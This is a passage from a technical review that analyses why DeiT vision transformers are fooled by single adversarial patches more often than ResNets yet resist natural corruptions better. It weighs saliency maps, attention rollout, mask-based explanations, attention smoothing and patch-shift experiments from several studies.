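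If the table includes only successful attacks, the clean value need not be exactly 0.51%, because attacks might succeed mostly where the clean map is already bright. However, the shares at the successful positions of a photograph can't add up to more than 100%, and DeiT-small averages about 120.5 successful positions per photograph (61.5% of 196). The average clean share at those positions is therefore at most 100/120.5, or 0.83%. The measured 1.98% is more than twice that limit, and the MAX score of 8.3% is ten times as high. So if the table covers the same attacks as the fooling rates, the patch does brighten its region on DeiT-small.

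For ResNet50, the limit is much looser, at 1.67%, so on this reading we can't be sure whether the patch darkens its region. ResNet50's successful attacks are more concentrated in the centre, where 36 positions make up 18% of the image but account for 24% of the successes. That alone would make little difference. If those positions held 40% of the gradient in a clean map, the expected clean share would rise only from 0.51% to 0.55%. A stronger link between success and brightness in individual photographs could raise it further.

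The patch's share of the gradient can also rise without any increase in the gradient inside the patch. If the gradient in the patch stayed the same while the gradient everywhere else fell by three quarters, the share would go from 0.51% to about 2%, close to DeiT-small's 1.98%. It would then be more accurate to say that the network had become less sensitive to the object. Comparing the total gradient before and after the attack would distinguish these explanations for each network, ideally using gradients of the logits so that changes in confidence don't affect the result, but Gu and colleagues report only shares.

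### How far the attack has converged

The gradient in a patch can shrink as the attack approaches a point where the score is flat. If the attack gets closer to such a point on ResNet than on DeiT, the patch would be brighter in DeiT's gradient map, but this difference would have little to do with attention weights.

There is some evidence that attacks on DeiT converge more slowly. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked several public models with a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner, using 250 steps. They then added momentum, which combines each new gradient with the previous ones to even out steps that point in different directions. This table gives the accuracy remaining under each attack.

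| Network | No attack | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% |

Adding momentum to the attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 6 points and that of the two DeiTs by 18 to 19 points. The ordinary attack, without momentum, had evidently fallen well short of finding the strongest patch for the DeiTs, and had come closer for ResNet50.

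Gu and colleagues used 40 times as many steps, so their attack may have come much closer to convergence. However, a pixel that always moves by 2/255 can't settle exactly on the best value. If the loss near that value has curvature k, meaning that its slope changes by k for each unit the pixel moves, then a pixel that ends up 2/255 away still has a slope of 2k/255. If the loss were four times as sharply curved on DeiT as on ResNet, the slope remaining in the patch could be four times as large. The results of Lovisotto and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, because momentum usually helps most on sharply curved functions, but they don't include measurements of the curvature or the final gradient.

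The attack might also have stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. Successful attacks took an average of 65 steps on DeiT-tiny and 342 on ResNet18, compared with 294 on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet50. If early stopping produced the extra gradient, the difference in share should be larger in the smaller pair, where attacks on DeiT took only a fifth as many steps as attacks on ResNet. It is slightly smaller, at 4.3 times compared with 4.7. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since there are just two pairs.

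One could separate these explanations by plotting the patch's gradient share every few hundred steps on both networks. If the DeiT's share kept falling towards the ResNet's, convergence would explain much of the difference.

### Gradients through the attention weights

Another possible cause is operator variation, the part of a self-attention layer's gradient that comes from the attention weights changing with the layer's input.

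A single self-attention step shows how this works. A vector that collects information from the patches receives the output

o = Σ_j α_j v_j

where α_j is the attention weight on patch j and v_j is the value of that patch. Write z_k for the number that the softmax turns into the weight on patch k. If patch k changes slightly, its value changes by dv_k and z_k changes by dz_k. Differentiating the softmax, with the query held fixed, gives

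do = α_k dv_k + α_k (v_k − o) dz_k

The first term is the effect through the value, with the attention weights held constant. The second is operator variation.

Both terms contain the factor α_k. If the adversarial patch's attention weight quadruples and nothing else changes, its gradient through this layer also quadruples. This is the best argument for Gu and colleagues' interpretation. But the second term also grows when the patch's value v_k is very different from the average o, even if its attention weight stays the same. An adversarial patch could well have an unusual value, so a high gradient share does not prove a high attention weight. DeiT-small also has many heads and layers, and their effects can add up or cancel.

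Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the second part to the first on a random natural photograph. The median ratio in the first six layers was between 0.028 and 0.049 for DeiT-S and between 0.034 and 0.066 for DeiT-T. They describe the contribution through the values as about 20 times larger. If the same held for attacked images, operator variation would be far too small to explain a fourfold difference in gradient share.

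That condition is uncertain because the measurement comes from one clean photograph. The median also leaves out extreme values, which could determine where a map's brightest pixel falls, and a small effect in each layer can build up across the network. The result makes operator variation an unlikely main cause of the higher SUM scores, but it is weaker evidence about the MAX scores.

The same measurement raises a problem for the claim that the patch attracts attention. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that a standard attack works mainly through the values and barely changes the attention weights, because the gradient treats those weights as almost constant. Gu and colleagues used such an attack. Either it changed the weights anyway, perhaps because it ran for so long, or the extra gradient has another source. Gradient maps can't show which, since the patch would brighten in both cases. Gu and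 colleagues' later experiment with smoothed attention weights is more relevant.

### Attention rollout and feature maps

Gu and colleagues also examined the attention weights directly, using attention rollout. On DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, the rollout maps of attacked images are visibly brighter at the patch, for patches of 16 and of 32 pixels. This supports the view that their attack shifted the weights, and it adds to the gradient result because rollout uses neither the values nor the classifier. However, they showed these maps only for selected images and reported no scores like MAX and SUM for them, so the size and frequency of the effect are unknown.

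Since rollout can't be computed for a ResNet, they averaged the ResNet's feature maps over all channels and laid the result over the photograph. The adversarial patch hardly showed up. The comparison is weak because a feature map records how strongly the units at each position respond, while rollout estimates how much information passes from each image patch to the class token. The last feature maps of a ResNet are also coarse, with only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the team used that layer, a 16-pixel adversarial patch had only a quarter of the area of one position and could be hard to see for that reason alone.

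The rollout maps therefore add evidence about DeiT, but the evidence for a difference between the architectures still comes almost entirely from the gradients.

### Attacks on other DeiT and ResNet models

Other researchers have confirmed that a single patch often fools DeiT more easily than ResNet, although they did not measure the patch's share of the gradient. In the results of Lovisotto and colleagues above, the attack without momentum made ResNet50 misclassify about 32% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 56% for DeiT-B and 71% for DeiT-T. They note that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a CNN, which fits the fooling rates by position.

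Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, attacked the official DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with no limit on how much a pixel could change. They compared three ways to choose which patch to attack: at random, by the strongest average gradient in the clean image, or, for DeiT only, by the most attention weight received in the fifth layer. The table gives the models' accuracy after an attack that changed one patch and used only the ordinary training loss.

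| Network | Random position | Strongest gradient | Most attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | – |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

With random patch positions, every DeiT does worse than the ResNet of similar size. The official models didn't share a training recipe, so this comparison is less controlled than Gu and colleagues', but it shows that the gap doesn't depend on their particular networks.

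Whether DeiT or ResNet is more robust to adversarial patches depends on the strength of the perturbation. When Fu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8/255, DeiT-S still classified 66.83% of images correctly, compared with 51.16% for ResNet-50. The two were about level at 64/255, and at 128/255 DeiT-S did worse, at 14.50% compared with 24.64% for ResNet-50. Changing only a few pixels within the patch also favoured DeiT. Gu and colleagues had found DeiT slightly more vulnerable even at 8/255. Fu and colleagues used the official ResNets, whereas Gu and colleagues had trained theirs with DeiT's recipe. Fu and colleagues also put the patches where they expected them to do the most damage. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

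In the same table, placing the patch where the gradient is strongest makes the attack clearly more effective than placing it at random on all three ResNets. It makes the attack less effective on DeiT-S and makes no difference on DeiT-B. The gradient map of a clean image therefore helps to predict where a patch will fool a ResNet, but not where it will fool a DeiT. This may be partly because the strongest gradient is often near the centre, where ResNets are more vulnerable anyway, while a DeiT is about equally vulnerable everywhere. Comparing attacks at strong-gradient and weak-gradient positions the same distance from the centre could separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of being near the centre.

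## Naturally corrupted patches, where the gradient comparison fails

A single adversarial patch fools a DeiT more often than a matched ResNet, but natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog fool the ResNet more often. Gu and colleagues tested these corruptions, which are not designed to fool a particular network, in the second half of their comparison. They could not explain the result with gradient maps, so they used other tools whose results are harder to compare.

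### Fooling rates

The team took 10,000 ImageNet images that both networks in a pair had classified correctly and corrupted a random selection of the 196 input patches in each. They used 15 types of corruption at the highest of five severity levels and averaged the fooling rate over all images and types.

| Corrupted patches | Part of the image | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
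| 32 | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 | 82% | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| 196 | 100% | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

Four corrupted patches hardly affect either architecture, although a single adversarial patch often fools both. DeiT has the lower fooling rate in every row of the table, and the team reports the same result at each of the five severity levels.

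The gap between the architectures is widest at 160 corrupted patches, at about 21 percentage points in both pairs. When the whole image is corrupted, it shrinks to 11 points in the larger pair and 5 in the smaller one. DeiT may make better use of the patches that are still clean, which fits Gu and colleagues' view that self-attention can ignore the damaged ones. The gap may also come partly from the artificial edges of the corrupted squares, which disappear when the whole image is corrupted. These edges coincide with the borders of DeiT's input patches, so no patch embedding contains one, while a ResNet's filters slide across all of them. Shifting the corrupted squares by half a patch would test this second explanation, but Gu and colleagues report natural corruption only for aligned squares.

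The advantage on fully corrupted images doesn't extend to every transformer either. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, list results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies the 15 corruption types to whole photographs. The CNN ConvNeXt-B has a corruption error of 46.8, compared with 54.4 for the transformer Swin-B, although the two are almost equal in size and in accuracy on clean images. (Lower is better.)

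### Why Gu and colleagues gave up gradients

Gu and colleagues give two reasons for not using gradient maps here. With only a few corrupted patches, both networks still classify the image correctly, and any slight change in the gradient is hidden by the map's noise. With a large corrupted area, the map becomes too noisy to interpret. They don't report measurements for either case.

Single maps are too noisy to compare by eye, but averaging over many images would reduce the noise. Since the team chose 32 of the 196 patches at random, those patches should contain on average 16.3% of the gradient in any network's clean maps. Suppose corruption weakens the gradient inside them by a fifth and leaves the rest unchanged. Their share would then fall to 13.5%. Nobody would notice this drop in a single map, but even if the share varied by 5 percentage points from image to image, the average over 10,000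 images would be accurate to about 0.05 points. Measuring the gradient share, as Gu and colleagues had done for adversarial patches, might therefore have worked for lightly corrupted images too.

The result would still have been hard to interpret, because a small gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores a patch. A large gradient is also ambiguous. On a blurred patch of a dog's face, it might mean that the blur is misleading the network, or just that a little more detail would raise the score.

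Averaging helps less with heavily corrupted images because noise is only part of the problem. A map without a recognisable object may accurately describe a network that has become sensitive to the corruption. However, ResNet50 still classifies 57% of the images correctly with 160 corrupted patches, so it must be using some of what remains of the image, and an unreadable map can't show which parts.

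### Rollout for one network, feature maps for the other

Gu and colleagues say they had no visualisation tool that was fair to both networks, so they used attention rollout for DeiT and channel-averaged feature maps for ResNet, as in their extra check on adversarial patches. The ResNet maps looked almost the same with and without corruption, and they concluded that ResNet treats corrupted patches as normal ones. In the DeiT maps, corrupted patches on the main object received less weight. With corrupted patches in the background, most of the weight stayed on the object, though according to the appendix these patches distracted DeiT slightly.

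That concession matters because a network that recognised and ignored damage should give corrupted patches less weight everywhere. The maps also fit a simpler explanation, in which a damaged patch on a dog loses weight because it looks less like a dog, while a noisy patch on a plain wall gains weight because it stands out.

The two tools also measure different things, so an unchanged ResNet map and a changed DeiT map don't establish a difference between the networks. For example, a position in a ResNet might have two channels, with weights of +1 and −1 for the correct class. If the clean patch gives activations of 4 and 0, and the corrupted patch gives 0 and 4, the channel average is 2 both times. The map therefore stays the same, even though the position's contribution to the class score falls from +4 to −4.

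Rollout has the opposite weakness. It can show a change that makes little difference to the classification, because it leaves out the values that the attention weights multiply. Its weights also add up to one, so when some patches lose weight, others have to gain it, whereas the average of a feature map has no fixed total.

An art-classification study has the same problem. Tonkes and Sabatelli (2022), in *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?*, compared networks on objects from the Rijksmuseum, using Grad-CAM for the CNN ConvNeXt, rollout for DeiT and a variant of Grad-CAM for Swin. For the three objects shown, ConvNeXt's maps changed much more than the transformers' when the researchers retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer, and the transformers' maps stayed closer to the centre.

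The choice of tool could explain part of this for DeiT. Rollout doesn't use the classifier, so training only the last layer can't affect the map. Grad-CAM does, so ConvNeXt's map can change for an additional reason. This doesn't account for Swin, whose maps also depended on gradients, but three objects are too few to settle the matter. Mixing tools is not unusual in this field. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) combined feature maps, attention maps and Grad-CAM.

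In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) used the same tool, Grad-CAM, on a large ViT and on BiT, a pre-trained ResNet, with corrupted images as input. They remarked that BiT's maps may look more appealing, but slight corruptions were enough to change its predictions. An appealing map therefore doesn't show that a network is robust.

Evidence also suggests that attention weights are not very stable under corruption. Guo and colleagues found that a few patches receive most of the weight in several transformers, including DeiT. In FAN, a transformer known for its robustness, adding noise to the whole image changed which patches received the most weight, and the clean and corrupted attention weights were extremely dissimilar. When they changed the network and its training to spread the weights more widely, the weights became more stable and the corruption error fell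 from 46.1 to 43.7. *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022) also shows pictures in which ordinary self-attention is less stable under noise, blur and weather effects than the alternatives it proposes.

These results don't directly contradict Gu and colleagues, who corrupted separate patches and looked at a summary of all layers. But the results make it less likely that DeiT's robustness comes from self-attention reliably filtering out damage. FAN was among the most robust networks even though its weights changed so much.

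### High-norm tokens in the background

Attention maps have another limitation, unrelated to corruption. The vectors a transformer processes are often called tokens, and a token's norm is the vector's length. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens that large ViTs output have roughly ten times the norm of the others. These tokens mostly belong to patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as those in a plain background, and show up as bright spots in attention maps.

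To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained linear models on single tokens from the largest version of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. The models could predict a patch's position with 41.7% accuracy from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were better for recognising the whole image. The linear models identified the type of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from high-norm tokens, compared with 17.1% from ordinary ones. On ImageNet the gap was smaller, with 69.0% for high-norm tokens and 65.8% for ordinary ones. When Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, they measured a wider ImageNet gap of 68.3% to 50.0%.

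Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network discards the content of uninformative patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on an empty sky therefore doesn't mean the sky mattered. Rollout can't correct for this because, in every layer, it credits at least half of a token to the token at the same position in the layer below, even if the network has overwritten most of its content. Corrupting a background patch also makes it less like its neighbours, so the network might stop using it for storage, and the map could change for that reason alone.

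It is unclear how much this affects Gu and colleagues' maps. Among the DINOv2 networks that Darcet and colleagues examined, only the three largest of six sizes had high-norm tokens. But DeiT-III, a successor to DeiT, had them at its base size, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found them even in its small version. Neither paper tested the original DeiT-small or DeiT-tiny. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 network where the token norms were normal, so removing all high-norm tokens from a map would not necessarily clean it up.

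Darcet and colleagues fix this by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens then disappear, and DeiT-III's ImageNet accuracy stays at 84.7%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by instead editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. Either method would make attention maps easier to read, but a ResNet has no attention map to compare them with.

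### Minimal sufficient regions

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared the two architectures without using gradients or attention weights as the explanation. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, which appeared at CVPR in 2024, they masked parts of images and recorded how the networks' confidence changed.

They divided each image into 7 by 7 squares and looked for the smallest sets of squares that were enough for a confident classification. A set N is a minimal sufficient explanation of an image I if

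f_c(N) ≥ 0.9 f_c(I)

and no smaller set within N also reaches this threshold. Here c is the class the network predicts for the full image, f_c(I) is its probability, and f_c(N) is the probability of the same class when only the squares in N are visible and blur covers the rest. There are 2⁴⁹ possible sets, far too many to test. The researchers therefore used a beam search, which follows only the most promising combinations at each step, in this case five.

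An image can have several minimal sets. From each one, the researchers removed one square at a time and counted the smaller sets for which the model kept at least half of its confidence on the full image. They stopped removing squares from a set once the confidence dropped below that level. The table gives averages per image over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Minimal sets | Squares per minimal set | Smaller sets with at least 50% of the confidence |
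|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

ResNet50 and DeiT-S both need only 7 or 8 of the 49 squares to classify an image confidently, so either can do it with about 85% of the image blurred, provided the right squares are visible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ResNet treats every corrupted patch as normal. The networks differ more in how they respond when further squares are blurred. DeiT-S and Swin-T lose confidence gradually, which Jiang and his co-authors call compositional behaviour. The ResNets lose it quickly, but newer ones have more alternative sets of squares that are enough for a confident classification, which they call disjunctive behaviour.

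The averages in the last column need some caution. A set of six squares has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, but ConvNeXt-T averages about 520 per minimal set. Either a few images with very large minimal sets dominate the average, or the search counts some subsets more than once. The exact figures also depend on the training run. Three new copies of DeiT-S averaged 3,731, with a standard deviation of 1,257. Three copies of a newer ResNet50 averaged 214, and the gap between the two models is far larger than this variation.

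### Normalisation or attention

ConvNeXt-T has no self-attention, but its count is more than twice that of DeiT-S, so self-attention is not necessary for compositional behaviour. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and Swin-T with smaller attention windows, then changed the normalisation.

Normalisation keeps activations in a similar range as they pass through the network. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in CNNs, rescales each channel separately. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, rescales all the channels together. Group normalisation divides the channels into groups and rescales each group together.

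| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller filters or windows, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller filters or windows, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller filters or windows, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

The smaller filters and windows lowered the count of smaller sets by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation lowered it by a further 78% in both networks, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Swin-T with batch normalisation still has self-attention, but its count is much closer to a ResNet's than to the original Swin-T's. Normalisation therefore explains far more of this difference than the choice between convolution and self-attention.

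Jiang and his co-authors suggest that batch normalisation allows a few channels to dominate because it doesn't balance channels against each other. Measurements of the last block support this, since the strongest channels stood out much more with batch normalisation. But normalisation isn't the only cause, because distillation from a CNN reduced DeiT-S's count from 2,408 to 468 without changing the normalisation. The researchers also didn't try the reverse experiment, which would use layer normalisation in a ResNet.

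This problem also affects the comparison of corrupted patches, because a standard ResNet uses batch normalisation and a DeiT uses layer normalisation, even when both are trained with the same recipe. Gu and colleagues found that changing a ResNet18's normalisation and filters could double the fooling rate of an adversarial patch. Such differences could partly explain DeiT's lower fooling rates under natural corruption, although none of these studies tested that directly.

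### Testing one network's masks on another

Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing to check whether two networks rely on the same parts of an image, which we can't infer from the number of sufficient sets. They first used the iGOS++ method to optimise a 28-by-28-cell mask showing which parts of the image matter most to one network. They then computed a second network's Insertion score by restoring the pixels of a blurred image in the mask's order of importance. They scaled the score so that 0 corresponds to the second network's confidence on fully blurred images and 1 to its confidence on the originals.

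| Mask made for | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T | Tested on DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.854 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 | 0.789 |
| Swin-T | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 | 0.848 |
| DeiT-S | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 1.008 |

Every network does best with its own masks. ResNet50 does clearly worse with masks from the other three networks, while those networks do fairly well with ResNet50's masks. Jiang and his co-authors infer that older CNNs use a narrower set of features, most of which newer networks also use.

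The table doesn't show a clear division between networks with and without self-attention. DeiT-S responds about equally well to masks from ResNet50 and from Swin-T. In a plot of all 19 networks by similarity, the ConvNeXt and Swin variants stayed near their own families even with batch normalisation. Normalisation thus strongly affects how quickly confidence falls, but doesn't seem to determine which parts of the image a network uses. Self-attention might contribute to the differences between families, but so might their other design choices.

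Some of the drop is also unrelated to architecture. When the researchers cross-tested copies of DeiT-S that differed only in their random seed, the average score was 0.926, about halfway between DeiT-S's scores with its own masks (1.008) and with ResNet50's (0.854). The comparison is approximate because the seed experiment used separately trained copies, but it suggests that different training runs alone could account for about half of the apparent drop.

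### The cost of masks and their artefacts

Searching with masks takes far longer than computing gradient maps. Finding all the smaller sets for one image took an average of 30 seconds for ResNet50 and 765 seconds for Swin-T on one graphics processor. At that rate, 5,000 images take about 42 hours for ResNet50 and 44 days for Swin-T. Masks also have to be coarse, because a fine mask can act like an adversarial perturbation and change the prediction without revealing what the network normally uses. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 squares covers four of DeiT's input patches, so this search can't isolate a single corrupted patch.

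The results also depend on what covers the hidden squares. Jiang and his co-authors repeated the search on a few networks, replacing the blur with plain grey, which adds sharp edges to the image.

| Network | Squares per minimal set, blur / grey | Smaller sets with at least 50% of the confidence, blur / grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 / 7.65 | 297 / 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 / 6.98 | 5,360 / 769 |
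| Swin-T | 8.01 / 6.99 | 7,268 / 1,374 |

Swin-T needs more squares than ResNet50 with blur but fewer with grey. It has the highest count of smaller sets in both versions, though its lead over ResNet50 shrinks from about 24 times with blur to 6 times with grey. The researchers didn't repeat the normalisation experiment with grey, so we don't know whether that effect would shrink too.

Blur is a natural corruption. A network that copes well with blur will keep more of its confidence when squares are removed, whether or not it combines evidence from many parts of the image. Part of the difference that Jiang and colleagues attribute to compositional behaviour could therefore come from the robustness to corruption that Gu and colleagues were trying to explain.

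## Testing the role of attention without saliency maps

A more direct test of whether self-attention makes ViTs vulnerable to adversarial patches is to change the network or the patch and measure the fooling rate again. But DeiT differs from ResNet in its patch embedding as well as its self-attention, and the embedding could also help an attacker who controls a whole input patch. A result is therefore evidence about attention only if the patch embedding can't explain it equally well.

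### Smoothed attention

Gu and colleagues modified DeiT's softmax so that no single patch could easily take most of the weight. They divided the scores that enter it by a temperature T:

α_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

Here z_j is the score of patch j and α_j is its attention weight. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary weights, and higher temperatures make them more even. Suppose the adversarial patch has a score of 3 and the other two patches have scores of 1 and 0.

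| Temperature | Weight of adversarial patch | Weight of patch with score 1 | Weight of patch with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.3 | 76.1% | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The team tried temperatures from 1 to 1.3. They report that smoothing made DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small harder to fool and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images, but they plot the effect without giving numbers. They take this as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability.

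Raising the temperature slightly lowers a patch's weight only if its score is above the weighted average of all the scores. Other patches, like the one with a score of 0 in the example, gain weight. If adversarial patches usually had low weights, raising the temperature should have made them more influential. The improvement suggests that they have fairly high weights, at least in the heads that matter most.

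But a lower weight also reduces the effect of whatever the patch passes on through its value. Smoothing would therefore help both against a patch that attracts extra weight and against one with an ordinary, fairly high weight but a harmful value. The mathematical argument for smoothing doesn't cover the second case, because it compares a layer's attacked and clean outputs using the same patch vectors for both, so only the weights differ. It also assumes that the adversarial patch's weight is close to one. Its conclusion that smoothing brings the attacked output closer to the clean one isn't always true either. If a patch left all the weights unchanged, the two outputs in this comparison would be the same without smoothing but usually different with it.

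The team also doesn't say whether they optimised new patches against the smoothed network. This matters because an attacker who knows about the smoothing can compensate for it. In the example, raising the adversarial patch's score from 3 to about 3.7 restores its weight of 84% at a temperature of 1.3. If the team reused the old patches, the lower fooling rate might just mean that the patches no longer fitted the network. These patches are very specific to the network they were made for. According to the supplement, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, 16-pixel patches made for one of the two DeiTs fooled the other in less than 2% of cases.

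One result counts somewhat against this explanation. Smoothing also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and self-attention, but made very little difference to Swin. If any small change to a network were enough to break the patches, Swin should have benefited too.

*PatchGuard* (2025) found a similar pattern without changing the softmax. It sorted brain scans into five groups by how many patches each patch attended to in the last layer of a ViT-base. The groups with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in both a normally trained and an adversarially trained network. This is only a correlation across images, so scans with widely spread attention may be harder to attack for other reasons.

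### Replacing or restricting self-attention

MLP-Mixer is a useful comparison because it keeps the patches but has no self-attention. It embeds each patch separately, as DeiT does, and then mixes information across all patches using the same weights for every image. Gu and colleagues trained MLP-Mixer, Swin, LeViT and several CNNs with the same settings as their other networks.

| Network | How pixels enter the network | How distant regions mix | Fooling rate, one patch |
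|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Overlapping filters | Convolution and pooling | 30.6% |
| Mixer-base | Separate patches | Fixed weights across all patches | 31.36% |
| Swin | Separate patches | Self-attention inside windows | Similar to CNNs |
| LeViT | Overlapping filters | Self-attention across the image | Between CNNs and ViTs |
| DeiT-small | Separate patches | Self-attention across the image | 61.5% |

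Mixer's fooling rate is almost the same as ResNet50's and about half of DeiT-small's. Mixer also splits the image into patches and mixes information across the whole image, so these two features are not enough to make a network as vulnerable as DeiT. This is the paper's best evidence that self-attention contributes to DeiT's vulnerability. Mixer also uses layer normalisation, as DeiT does, so normalisation is unlikely to explain the whole gap between DeiT and ResNet.

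Mixer-base is still only one network, and lacking self-attention is not its only difference from DeiT-small. It has more than twice as many parameters, and it averages all its patch vectors before classifying the image, whereas DeiT classifies from the class token alone. An average over 196 vectors may be harder to corrupt through a single patch. Testing a DeiT that averaged its patch vectors, or a Mixer with a class token, would help separate the effect of averaging from that of self-attention.

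Swin shows that self-attention doesn't always make a network easy to fool. Gu and his co-authors suspect that its windows are responsible, because a patch can directly influence only the patches in the same window, and the windows shift from layer to layer. But Swin also starts with input patches only 4 pixels wide, so an adversarial patch 16 pixels wide covers 16 of them, and it averages positions at the end instead of using a class token. LeViT is even harder to interpret, because it replaces the patch embedding with convolutions but keeps self-attention. Its intermediate fooling rate would make sense if the patch embedding and self-attention both contributed to DeiT's vulnerability.

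Self-attention isn't necessary for a high fooling rate either, as the team's ResNet18 with weight standardisation and group normalisation showed on small photographs.

### Moving a finished patch

In another experiment, the team made a patch for one position in a photograph, moved it without changing its pixels, and tested it again. The table gives fooling rates after the move, in per cent. The first three rows cover shifts along one axis of the image, and shifts along the other axis gave similar results.

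| Shift | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |

A shift of 16 pixels puts the adversarial patch exactly on a neighbouring input patch. On DeiT-tiny, the patch then works over ten times as often as after a one-pixel shift. Gu and colleagues call such patches "highly effective", which is fair for DeiT-tiny but not for DeiT-small, where more than nine in ten fail.

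They attribute the result to attention, which an aligned patch can still misdirect. The patch embedding is a simpler explanation for much of it. When the adversarial pattern shifts by 16 pixels, its 768 colour values stay in the same order within the new input patch, so the embedding matrix produces the same vector and only the added position vector changes. When the pattern shifts by one pixel, almost every value is multiplied by a different column of the matrix, and one row or column of pixels falls into the next input patch. Since the pattern is close to random noise, the resulting vector can be completely different.

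Self-attention probably also contributes to the transfer, because it computes queries, keys and values with the same weights at every position, so the same vector can have a similar effect elsewhere. But the patch's key and value both come from that vector, so the experiment can't show whether the patch works by attracting attention weight or by passing on a harmful value. Repeating the experiment on Mixer would be informative, because Mixer has the same kind of embedding but different mixing weights for each position.

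The ResNet results also point towards the embedding. Neighbouring positions in a standard ResNet's last layer are 32 pixels apart in the image, so shifting the patch by 32 pixels should move the network's response to it by exactly one position, except near the edges and where neighbouring pixels affect it. Yet the shifted patch still fails more than 99% of the time. A likely reason is that a ResNet's filters combine the patch with its surroundings from the first layer, so the attack depends on what is next to it. DeiT's patch embedding excludes the surroundings.

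The supplement reports the same pattern for patches of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate was 5.25% after a shift of 4 pixels, 34.5% after 16 and 22% after 64. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were 12.75%, 54% and 30.75%. The rates for the ResNets stayed between about 6% and 12% for all three shifts. Alignment clearly matters for DeiT, but distance does too, perhaps because of the position vectors.

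A 16-pixel patch was much less effective when moved to a different photograph. It fooled DeiT-small in 2.1% of cases and DeiT-tiny in 6.4%, compared with 3.5% for ResNet50. At least part of the patches' effect must depend on the rest of the photograph, because patches that worked simply by attracting attention in any image should have transferred better.

### Patches that straddle several input patches

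A finished patch can fail after it is shifted, even if an attacker could make a new patch that works in the new position. The test with randomly placed patches comes closer to measuring what an attacker can achieve without alignment. Those patches still fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, down from 61.5%.

Gu and colleagues say that attention is harder to mislead when the attacker controls only some of an input patch's pixels. A randomly placed square of 16 by 16 pixels covers, on average, about 56% of the input patch it overlaps most. Lovisotto and colleagues tested an aligned attack patch of 12 by 12 pixels, which covers the same share of one input patch. Reducing the attack patch's width from 16 to 12 pixels raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 17.6% for DeiT-T and from 13.1% to 39.2% for DeiT-B.

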